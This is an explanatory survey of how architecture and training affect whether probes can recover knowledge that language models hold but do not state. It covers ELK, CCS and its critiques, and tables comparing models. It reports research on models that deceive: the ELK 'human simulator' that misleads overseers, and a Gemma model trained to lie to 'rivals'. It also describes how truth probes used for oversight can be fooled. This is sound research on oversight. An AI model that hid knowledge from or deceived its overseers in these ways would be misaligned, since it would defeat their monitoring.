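# How architecture and training affect the recoverability of latent knowledge in language models

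## What it means to recover knowledge that a model does not state

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each token (a word or a piece of one) is to come next in a text or to fill a gap in it. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which can contain information that does not appear in the text it produces. For example, a simple classifier that reads the activations can pick out the right answer to a question that the model answers wrongly.

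*Latent knowledge* is information that a model holds in its weights or activations, whether or not it appears in the output. *Recoverability* is how well a particular method can extract that information, given a particular kind of access to the model and set of labelled examples. "Knowledge" is a loose word here, and none of the measurements depends on a model having beliefs as a person does.

Much of the interest in recovering latent knowledge comes from people who want to oversee AI systems. Developers train models to please users, refuse some requests and occasionally deny things, and overseers want to know whether such training destroys information or only keeps it out of the output.

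### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure then picks the actions whose predicted footage looks best to human judges. Some action sequences are too complicated for the judges to follow, and one of these might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera so that the footage still looks fine. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must somewhere represent the fact that the camera would stop showing the room as it is.

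More cameras would help only up to a point, since a capable enough system could find plans that fool all of them. If the judges could instead ask the predictor whether the footage is genuine, they could reject bad plans without understanding how the tampering works. The obvious approach is to attach a question-answering component, the reporter, to the predictor and train it on easy scenes where people can tell what happened. But two different reporters would pass that training. A *direct translator* maps the predictor's internal variables onto human terms, while a *human simulator* computes what a person would conclude from the footage. Their answers are identical on easy scenes, so the training loss cannot distinguish them. When a camera has been doctored well enough to fool people, however, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Mistakes in the human labels even favor the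 human simulator, because only it reproduces them. When ARC announced the report, it identified the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a person's.

Most experiments on language models tackle an easier version of this problem, in which the experimenter knows which statements are true. The experimenter can therefore train a classifier on some of the statements and measure how well it does on the rest. These experiments leave out the cases that worried ARC, where nobody can supply a label.

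### Hidden states, architectures and stages of training

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector, a list of numbers, for every token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a common subject of these experiments, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so even a ten-token prompt yields more than a million numbers to search.

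A model's architecture determines which tokens can influence a hidden state. In an encoder-only model such as BERT, each token's state can depend on the whole text. In a decoder-only model such as GPT or Llama, it can depend only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's state can therefore reflect the entire prompt, so many experimenters read the state there. In an encoder-decoder model such as T5, the encoder's states can depend on the whole input, and the decoder uses them to generate the output token by token.

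The pretraining objective is what the model first learns to predict. Masked language modelling blanks out some words and trains the model to fill them in from the text on both sides. Causal language modelling trains it to predict the next word. Encoders are usually trained with masked modelling and decoders with causal modelling, so a difference between BERT and GPT could come from the architecture or the objective.

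Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning uses judgements of which answer is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) typically trains a second model to predict those judgements, then rewards the language model for answers that the second model rates highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains the language model directly on pairs of judged answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests. All of these methods grade the model's outputs, and they change its hidden states only as a side effect.

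### Training and scoring a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's hidden state. To build one for truth, an experimenter runs labelled true and false statements through the model, saves the hidden state h at a chosen layer and token for each, and fits a logistic regression. The regression finds a weight vector w and a constant b such that σ(w·h + b) is near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones, where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The model does not change. If w separates true from false statements, it is a *truth direction* in the space of hidden states. Since h often has more entries than the experimenter has examples, the fit also penalises large weights (regularisation), which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training set. Most probes need labels, but contrast-consistent search looks for a truth direction without them.

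The usual score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Probe error is 1 minus AUROC. AUROC does not depend on the cut-off between yes and no, so comparing it with a model's actual answers is harder than it may seem.

Vera (2026), in *Intention Collapse*, made a formal definition out of this procedure:

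Recov(I; Z) = AUROC(f(I), Z)

I is the set of hidden states at selected layers, taken at the last position of the prompt, before the model emits its first output token. Z is the thing to predict, such as whether the model's answer will be correct, and f is a regularised logistic regression. The timing matters because a later state may contain the answer the model has already written.

Vera split the data by problem and kept every version of a problem in the same part, so that the probe was not tested on problems it was trained on. But with 200 problems per model and benchmark, a 60/20/20 split leaves only 120 for training and 40 for testing, while the probe has tens of thousands of features. Several probes scored far better on their training data than on the test data. A Recov figure from so few problems is a rough indication at best. The figure also depends on f, which is part of the definition,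 so the same model would get a different one with another classifier, other layers or more labels.

### When a high score means little

The simplest check on a probe is to shuffle the training labels and fit it again. Its accuracy on new data should fall to chance; if it stays higher, something is wrong with the procedure. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for the parity of a sequence had between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy when trained on shuffled labels, and at least 99.97% when trained on the real ones.

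A powerful probe may also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this on ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, and also trained them on a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurs. Nothing in ELMo's training could have taught it those tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap between a probe's two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. The hidden layer improved accuracy on parts of speech by only 0.1 points but let the probe memorise far more, which is a good argument for linear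 probes.

Ranking representations by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 points versus 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that word identity is easier to read from it. Ranking two architectures by raw probe accuracy could be misleading for the same reason.

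*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks reward pure memorization and hardly resemble language, because they give each word one fixed tag, whereas a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the model had random weights. The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so selectivity does not cleanly measure either.

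It is more useful to design the control around a specific shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether its probes might detect only a state's position and predict the success rate typical of that position. It shuffled labels among states at the same position, and all 50 real probes still beat their shuffled controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Another possible shortcut is wording that reveals the label, which *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports in many public safety datasets. That paper addressed the problem by building pairs of examples that differ only in the words that determine the label.

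Another control replaces the trained weights with random ones. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) explains why a probe can succeed even on a random network. If a network computes enough random nonlinear functions of its input, some weighted sum of them approximates almost any smooth target. In the paper's simulation, a random network about 100 units wide allowed a near-perfect linear readout of the two variables that generated its input. On DINOv3, an image model, a linear probe explained 88% of the variation in the positions of objects in a scene. With random weights in the same architecture, it explained 33%, or 66% with a better-tuned regularization penalty. The two networks differed more sharply in the share of the representation's total variance that followed those positions, which was 18% with trained weights and 2% with random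 ones.

Kutluozen and colleagues tested only vision models, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that truth probes on a language model with random weights stay near chance. But the argument about random features is general, so probes for other properties still need to be tested on a model with random weights.

### Present, decodable, sayable, used

Even if a probe passes its controls, "the model knows" can mean four different things: that the information is present in the hidden state, that a limited probe can decode it, that someone can get the model to state it, or that the model uses it to produce its answer.

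For presence, the standard measure is mutual information. The entropy H(Y) of a variable is the uncertainty about it, one bit for a fair coin. The mutual information is the part of that uncertainty that goes away once an observer sees X:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

This observer has unlimited computing power, which makes the measure nearly useless for judging a model. By the data processing inequality, no computation on X can raise its mutual information with Y. Hidden states are computed from the prompt, so the raw prompt has at least as much mutual information with the answer as any layer of any fixed model, however good.

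Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with intercepted messages in cipher. For an unlimited observer they are as informative as the plain text. For everyone else they are noise. The proposed remedy is to name the family V of predictors that the observer may use. H_V(Y|X) is then the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can reach when it sees X, where log loss is the penalty −log p for having given probability p to what turned out to be the case. H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity without X. *V-information* is the improvement:

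I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

This is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible predictor, and the information available to a linear probe if V contains only logistic regressions. These two quantities can differ greatly. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a highly nonlinear encoding can hold a lot of information of which little is usable. A larger V narrows that gap, but Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on the estimation error that increases as V grows more complex, so a powerful probe needs more labels before its score is reliable.

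Computation can create V-information. Decrypting a message makes its content usable without adding information, and a network can do something similar to its own states. For example, suppose a state has two entries, a and b, each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is whether they match. No weighted sum of a and b ranks the matches above the mismatches better than chance. If a layer then computes the product ab, a linear probe can read the label perfectly. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports a comparable effect in Gemma-2-9B. When the prompt stated a secret bit, a linear probe could read it by layer 4. When the model had to infer the bit from two quantities and a rule for comparing them, the probe's score stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000.

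Further training can have the same effect on a whole model. If fine-tuning leads a model to compute ab where it previously represented only a and b, probe accuracy rises even though no new fact has entered the weights. If fine-tuning removes that step, accuracy falls even though the model still represents a and b. So a change in probe accuracy after training is, by itself, poor evidence that the model has learned or forgotten a fact.

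Elicitation uses prompts, worked examples or further training to get a model to state the knowledge it holds. It can miss knowledge that a probe detects, but it can also produce correct answers that a probe does not find, because a model that reasons at length before answering performs new computation.

It is harder to show that a model uses the information a probe reads. A common test is to push the hidden state along the probe's direction and check whether the output changes. Jayabahu tried this on a Gemma-2-9B that had learned, through rewards, to report a secret bit truthfully to an "ally" and falsely to a "rival". One probe read the true bit perfectly, but pushing along its direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. In a Gemma that was only instructed to deceive rivals, pushing along the direction of a worse truth probe changed the answers more than pushing along that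 of a better one, so the best place to read information may not be the place where it affects the answer.

### Where the right answer goes missing

When a model answers wrongly but a probe of its final hidden state recovers the right answer, it does not follow that the model discarded the information between that state and its output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a small counterexample.

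Let Z be a label that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the final hidden state R equal Z. From R the model computes a score for each possible answer, S = (0, Z − 2), and gives the answer with the higher score. The second score is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1, so the first is always higher. The model therefore always answers 0 and is wrong half the time. A probe of R gives the correct label in every case the model gets wrong. The second score also reveals Z, so the information is lost only when the model picks the higher score.

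In general the scores are a function of the state, and the answer Ẑ is a function of the scores, so data processing gives

H(Z|R) ≤ H(Z|S) ≤ H(Z|Ẑ)

In the example these are 0, 0 and 1 bit. Comparing the probe with the answer covers both steps at once. To find out whether the scores lack information, an experimenter has to train a second decoder on the scores and compare it with the probe on the same trials.

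Ravulapalli and Chadha ran that comparison on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with public checkpoints from throughout its pretraining. Each prompt listed six pairings of a name with a task, then distracting text, then a question about one of the pairs. On the 193 test questions that the final checkpoint got wrong, the state decoder had no detectable advantage over the score decoder (the difference in log loss was −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.179 to 0.162). At an early checkpoint, the score decoder did much better, by 1.811. Ideal decoders could not produce that result, because the scores contain no information that the state lacks. With 20 training examples per class, the fitted decoders were evidently far from ideal, so the null result at the final checkpoint may also be unreliable.

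A real model can fail almost exactly as in the counterexample. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did, but the model answered yes every time. A linear probe, tested on forms of argument absent from its training data, reached an AUROC of 0.964. The margin between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" also ranked the conclusions well, with an AUROC of 0.887, so the probe's result did not by itself show that the knowledge was concealed. The model always answered yes because every margin was on the "yes" side of zero, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above it. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt did about as well. The probe's AUROC was only 0.076 higher than the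 margin's, and in the 8-billion-parameter model of the same family the difference was 0.008.

The base version of the 0.6B model already had the offset, so preference tuning did not create it. The experiments covered only synthetic English tasks and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Part of the probe's success came from the plausibility of the conclusions, since a probe still reached 0.817 when the model never saw the premises.

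Liu, Casper and colleagues had reached a similar view on factual questions in *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023). They compared two ways of getting an answer from two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J: a query, which ranks the possible answers by the probability the model gives them, and a linear probe of the last layer. On GPT-J, the probe was more accurate than the query on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions; 62.5% against 61.8%), SciQ (science exam questions; 88.6% against 84.1%) and CREAK (true and false claims; 71.0% against 50.4%).

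To test whether the probe was recovering knowledge that the model had but did not state, they sorted the disagreements between probe and query by confidence. They used the word "deception", in quotation marks, only for cases where the probe was confidently right and the query confidently wrong. Such cases were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. On the other datasets, one of the two methods was usually unsure. Often the query was confidently wrong while the probe was uncertain, which they call confabulation, or each method did better on different questions. A weighted average of the two beat the probe alone in four of six comparisons, and on SciQ it raised GPT-J's accuracy to 90.5%. If the probe had measured what the model believed and the query had given only a distorted version of it, adding the query should have improved accuracy very little.

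Most of the probe's advantage came from calibration. A predictor is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time, and the probes came much closer to this than the queries. Casper, in a talk also called *Cognitive Dissonance*, attributed this to the probe having trained on many labelled examples when the model had seen none. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on such examples, its answers scored 6.9 points higher than the original model's probe on SciQ and 4.0 higher on CREAK, but 1.7 lower on BoolQ.

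CREAK is a doubtful test, since querying did no better than chance and the researchers suspect that a better prompt would change the result. A larger limitation is that GPT2-XL and GPT-J are base models, so their errors cannot show what happens after a developer trains a model to please or to deny. The calibration effect does recur in newer models. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that a probe of GLM-4.7-Flash had a calibration error of 0.054, against 0.287 for the model's verbally stated confidence, but no significant gain in ranking after a control for leakage. On a related model, GLM-4.5-Air, the probe improved both calibration and ranking. Concealment remains possible, but a probe counts as evidence of it only if it beats the best use of the model's own scores.

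### Hidden, moved and lost

Experimenters study how training affects latent knowledge by probing a model before and after training. They can fit a *frozen probe* once, usually on the earlier model, and apply it unchanged to the later one, or they can train a new *refitted probe* on each model. The results from both kinds of probe, together with the model's answers, distinguish three outcomes.

| Outcome | Model's output | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
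|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | fails | works | not needed |
| Moved | fails | fails | works |
| Lost | fails | fails | fails, as does every other method tried |

An overseer can still reach hidden information with an existing monitor, but information that has moved requires a new probe and new labels from the changed model. Real cases can mix these outcomes. When Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a model through reinforcement learning on a coding reward, the accuracy of a probe frozen on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of refitted probes fell to 0.792. The frozen probe's accuracy declined partly because the probe was out of date, but the figures do not cleanly separate information that moved from information that vanished.

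Calling knowledge "lost" can only mean that the methods tried did not find it. A failed linear probe rules out only linear decoders at one layer and one token, for one set of labels. A nonlinear probe, another layer, more examples or fine-tuning might still succeed. Restricting the predictors to a smaller family cannot raise V-information, provided the smaller family predicts equally well without the state.

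A probe can score far below chance while the information is intact. Jayabahu fitted a truth probe on the reward-trained Gemma-2-9B using only its conversations with allies, and the probe scored an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. The true bit and the answer that the task calls for are the same with allies but opposite with rivals. Fitting on allies alone therefore cannot distinguish the two, and a probe that tracks the called-for answer will rank the truth backwards with rivals. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, although it may have read a leftover copy of the bit from the prompt.

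Refitting a probe can itself produce a false alarm. When Jayabahu changed only the system prompt of Llama-3.1-8B, a refitted probe scored 0.080 on conversations with rivals, while a frozen probe scored 0.986. Both scored perfectly on conversations with allies. This is a small-scale example of ARC's problem with two reporters, which agree wherever the overseer has labels but disagree where the model deceives. Jayabahu's repair needs labelled examples of deception, which an overseer who has never caught the model deceiving anyone may not have.

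## One truth-finding method on six models

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a truth probe that needs no labels, and tested it on encoder-only, decoder-only and encoder-decoder models. The paper was also an early comparison of how much one method recovers from different architectures. The models are now old, and later work has undercut the original explanation of why CCS works, but the results are still useful, mainly because they show how many things besides architecture can affect a probe's score.

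### How CCS works

CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. For each yes-or-no question, the experimenter writes a contrast pair, in which x⁺ is the question answered "Yes" ("Are cats mammals? Yes") and x⁻ is the same question answered "No". Other tasks might use answers such as "positive" and "negative". One text in each pair is true and the other is false, but the method gets no information about which.

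The experimenter runs both texts through the model and saves the last token's hidden state for each, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻). These states differ in two ways: one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" state μ⁺ from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state μ⁻ from every "No" state:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺  and  φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

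This normalisation preserves the difference in truth because "Yes" is right for some questions and wrong for others. If "Yes" were always right, the subtraction would remove that difference too. Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in their datasets, which requires knowing them. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* later reported that CCS can fail without that balance.

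The probe has the usual form, p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b), but it is fitted to two losses instead of labels:

L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would meet this condition, so the confidence loss penalises a pair unless one of its probabilities is near zero. For example, a probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25. Burns and colleagues trained ten times, each time from random weights, and kept the probe with the lowest loss.

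To answer a question, CCS averages the two estimates that "Yes" is right:

p̃ = ½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))]

In the example this is 0.85, so the answer is "Yes" if high scores mean "true". The losses do not determine whether high scores mean "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues computed each probe's accuracy under both interpretations and reported the higher one, which uses one bit of information from the test labels. They also described a way to choose the interpretation without labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one of them must be false, so their conjunction is false, and the group that contains the conjunction is the false one.

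### What the six models showed

The tests used ten datasets, covering sentiment, news and encyclopedia topics, logical entailment, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. Burns and colleagues took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), trained on 60% of them and tested on the rest. They used about nine prompt wordings per dataset and took activations from each model's last layer.

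They compared CCS with two other methods. One was the model's own answer, calibrated by moving the cut-off until half the predictions fell on each side. Calibration raised this method's average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. The other was a logistic regression trained with labels on the same hidden states, which they treated as a ceiling for CCS.

| Model | Architecture | Parameters (billions) | Calibrated output (%) | CCS (%) | Supervised probe (%) |
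|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | encoder-only | about 0.4 | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | encoder-only | about 1.5 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | decoder-only | 6 | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | encoder-decoder | 11 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | encoder-decoder | 11 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |

The sizes for RoBERTa, DeBERTa and UnifiedQA are those of the largest public versions, which are probably the ones in the experiment.

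The sixth model was T0, another encoder-decoder derived from T5, whose largest version also has 11 billion parameters. Its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test examples, whereas UnifiedQA had been trained on only one, BoolQ. T0's output scored 90.5%, the same as its supervised probe, while CCS scored 77.6%. Because the output score partly reflects questions from T0's training data, Burns and colleagues left the model out of their averages.

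Over the other five models, CCS averaged 71.2%, four points above the calibrated output. It also depended less on the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, against 6.1 for the output. But the supervised probe averaged 83.7%, so CCS missed much of the information a linear probe could recover.

The table provides little evidence about the effect of architecture. DeBERTa and RoBERTa are both encoder-only but differ by 16.4 points on CCS, while RoBERTa and the decoder-only GPT-J differ by 0.4. For the encoder-decoder models, Burns and colleagues used whichever half generally gave CCS the lower loss, which was the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA. The table therefore compares four encoders with one decoder, GPT-J, and anything peculiar to GPT-J would look like a property of decoders.

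T5 and UnifiedQA make a better comparison, because UnifiedQA is T5 after fine-tuning on question answering. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the model's output by 21.6 points, its CCS score by 10.6, and the accuracy of a supervised probe by only 5.2. Since the probe improved so little, most of the knowledge in UnifiedQA's answers was already linearly decodable from T5, even though T5's own output mostly failed to reflect it.

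Some of that contrast arises because the supervised probe had less room to improve. Fine-tuning removed 52% of the output's errors and 34% of the probe's, a smaller gap than the gains of 21.6 and 5.2 points suggest. The probes were refitted on each model, so the comparison cannot show whether the information stayed in the same direction.

Across the other rows, size and pretraining data vary along with architecture. The largest model has roughly 30 times as many parameters as the smallest, and size itself affects probe scores. Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned the two encoder-only models on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second follows from the first, because masked language models do not readily answer questions. They then ran CCS on the fine-tuned versions. Judging entailment is similar to judging truth, so the fine-tuning could have made truth easier to find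 in those two models.

One test suggests that CCS does not need the MNLI training. On Amazon product reviews, CCS scored 93.7% on a DeBERTa trained only to fill in masked words, about the same as on the fine-tuned version. Calibrated predictions from the last token's output scored 71.6%, but the experimenters had put the word "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the prompt, so that output should reveal little about it. This was a single, easy dataset, and fine-tuning may have mattered more on the others. Later experiments control for more of these differences by using encoders and decoders trained on the same data.

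### The misleading prefix

Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models answer wrongly without changing what they knew. They put a list of questions with absurd answers before each prompt, for example that the 1992 Olympics were held on the moon. A model trained to imitate text might then continue with more wrong answers. The list clearly hurt only UnifiedQA's answers. It barely affected most of the other models, and GPT-J's accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.2%.

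| Method on UnifiedQA | No prefix (%) | With prefix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated output | 80.4 | 70.9 |
| CCS on decoder states | 81.0 | 73.5 |
| CCS on encoder states | 82.1 | 83.8 |

This looks like hidden knowledge, since the output got worse while the encoder states remained just as readable. But it is not good evidence about deception. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the cause may have been the unfamiliar format rather than the falsehoods. On film reviews, the prefix shifted UnifiedQA's probabilities away from "positive" and "negative" and towards irrelevant tokens, many of them numbers like those in the prefix.

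The encoder and decoder belong to the same model, so size, training data and fine-tuning cannot explain why CCS held up on the encoder but not on the decoder. Architecture could explain it, but the decoder is also closer to the output, so its states may have more in common with the answer the model is about to give. The inputs also differed. The experimenters gave the encoder both the question and the proposed answer when they read its states. When they read the decoder's states, they gave the encoder only the question and gave the answer to the decoder.

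Other results suggest that distance from the output matters. In both T5 and UnifiedQA, CCS did better on middle layers than on the last ones. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) saw a similar pattern in GPT-J, which has no encoder. When he added distracting text after the answer, CCS worked much better on earlier layers than on the last. He tentatively suggested that the last layer of a GPT model, at the last token, should mainly hold what the model needs to predict the next word. But a supervised probe still did well there, which he could not explain.

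So depth can produce this kind of difference within a single architecture, though architecture may also contribute in UnifiedQA. Testing for that would require giving the encoder and decoder the same input and comparing layers at a similar distance from the output.

### Does CCS find truth?

Burns and colleagues motivated CCS by arguing that few features other than truth would be consistent under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the CCS losses equally well.

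Let h be such a property, for example whether a film review mentions a dog, with h = 1 if it does and 0 if not. Suppose a probe gives p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then

L_consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

L_confidence = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

The loss is at its minimum, and the probe's "answer" to every question is whether the review mentions a dog. A second theorem applies to any probe and any desired set of answers. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired one, replacing each of its two probabilities p with 1 − p gives the desired answer without changing the loss, provided the confidence term treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, as a corrected version of the term does.

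The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. In practice, the result depends on which features stand out in the hidden states, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when a feature other than truth stands out. They used T5, T5-FLAN-XXL (an instruction-tuned version of T5), and Chinchilla (a decoder-only model with 70 billion parameters).

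In the simplest test, "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of each film-review prompt. On Chinchilla, CCS's accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to chance. Many of the probes instead learned to tell the two words apart perfectly. The feature a probe found depended on its random starting weights.

A more realistic version inserted an opinion, also chosen at random, from a character called Alice, and the probes then tended to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may not have been tracking an opinion, since a probe could get the same score by checking whether the proposed answer repeated Alice's word.

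In a third test, the prompt described Alice, an anti-capitalist who gives wrong answers whenever a text is about a company. The prompt did not include her answer to the final question, but almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave the answer she would have given.

Supervised probes worked well throughout these experiments, so the correct answers were still linearly decodable and CCS had picked out something else. A low CCS score in the table of models may therefore mean that truth is less prominent in a model's states, rather than that the states contain less information about it. DeBERTa's lead over RoBERTa, for instance, is 16.4 points with CCS but 6.3 with a supervised probe.

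Fine-tuning also seems to affect prominence. The distractions had less effect on the instruction-tuned T5-FLAN-XXL than on plain T5. Probes on T5 and Chinchilla tracked Alice's view after it was stated once, while probes on T5-FLAN-XXL did so only after it was repeated several times. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning is the reason, but they had only this one pair of models to compare.

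If the consistency loss does not single out truth, something else must explain why CCS often works. Much of the credit probably belongs to the contrast pairs. Burns and colleagues had also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variance, on the differences between paired states. It averaged 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS. The two methods turn out to be closely related, as Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, show. Let X and Y be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" states along some direction. Normalisation gives both a mean of zero, so

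Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The first two terms are large when the states lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PCA therefore favors roughly the same properties as CCS.

Roger had found reasons for caution about CCS before Farquhar and colleagues published. Probes with random, untrained weights scored surprisingly well, partly because the scoring rule reverses a probe's answers if its accuracy falls below 50%. CCS did better, but not by a huge margin. When he made each new probe perpendicular to all the earlier ones, he found at least 20 directions that worked. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered accuracy only from 92% to 91%.

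### Replies and later variants

One possible reply is that a model has only a few truth-like features, so a little extra information would be enough to pick out the right one, as Burns (2022) argued in *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing what many different groups and individuals believe helps a model predict internet text. Each of those sets of beliefs could be consistent under negation, so adding more rules of logic to the loss would not separate them from the model's own knowledge. This is the same problem as ARC's human simulator, except that the model may simulate many humans.

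The distractions are easier to deal with. Laurito and colleagues explain why "Banana" need not cancel out, even though it appears in both halves of a pair. Suppose the difference between the "positive" and "negative" states is d_B when the prompt ends in "Banana" and d_S when it ends in "Shed". With equal numbers of each, normalisation subtracts the average, (d_B + d_S)/2, from each difference. That leaves (d_B − d_S)/2 for "Banana" and its negative for "Shed", which is the kind of contrast that CCS is designed to find.

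Laurito and colleagues' remedy, Cluster-Norm, averages the two states in each pair, which largely cancels out the truth signal. It then groups pairs with similar averages and normalises each group separately. When random words were added to film reviews, this raised CCS accuracy on Mistral-7B from 0.53 to 0.77, compared with 0.94 for a supervised probe. The distractions also had a weaker effect in some of these experiments than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. But Cluster-Norm did not reduce CCS's sensitivity to the prompt. On a set of true and false claims, CCS scored 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.76 with one that introduced a careful Professor Smith. With Cluster-Norm, it scored 0.65 and 0.76. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not separate a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

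Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two losses separately and together on Llama-2-7B. On film reviews, CCS scored 87% with both losses, 81% with only the confidence loss and 60% with only the consistency loss. They found that the confidence loss pulls the probe towards directions in which the states vary a lot, and contrast pairs often make truth one of those directions. A direction with almost no variation easily satisfies the consistency loss, because every probability along it is close to 0.5.

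They replaced the losses with an eigenvalue problem, which has an exact solution, so the result does not depend on random starting weights. Solving it gives a ranked list of directions, each with a number for how strongly the paired states contrast along it. If one number stands out, the dataset has probably isolated a single feature. On COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, two numbers stood out. The first direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, and the second predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy. The method can show that there are several candidates, but someone still has to work out which one represents truth.

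Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, returned to the comparison of architectures with 16 models of 110 million to 9 billion parameters. Their polarity-aware CCS pairs a harmful statement with a safe one, adds "Yes" and "No" to each, and checks whether the four resulting scores fit together. Accepting the safe statement should go with rejecting the harmful one. One of their measures, the contradiction index, is

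CI = p(safe, Yes) · p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) · p(harmful, No)

The measure is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. A low value is not enough to show coherence, because a probe that gives low scores to everything also gets a low value. In the paper's illustration, a case with no clear preference scores 0.13, which is better than the 0.17 for a case that separates the statements well.

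Encoders and decoders differed by only 0.009 in median accuracy, though the encoders' results varied less from layer to layer. The layer counts imply that this comparison covered only the models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. In that group, just 19% of layers reached an accuracy of 0.625 on the two main datasets, so the medians may be close mainly because most layers of both kinds were near chance. Instruction-tuned models had higher accuracy and lower contradiction scores than their base versions, which fits the results on T5-FLAN-XXL. This comparison also measures how clearly CCS separates the statements, and a supervised probe might have found a smaller difference.

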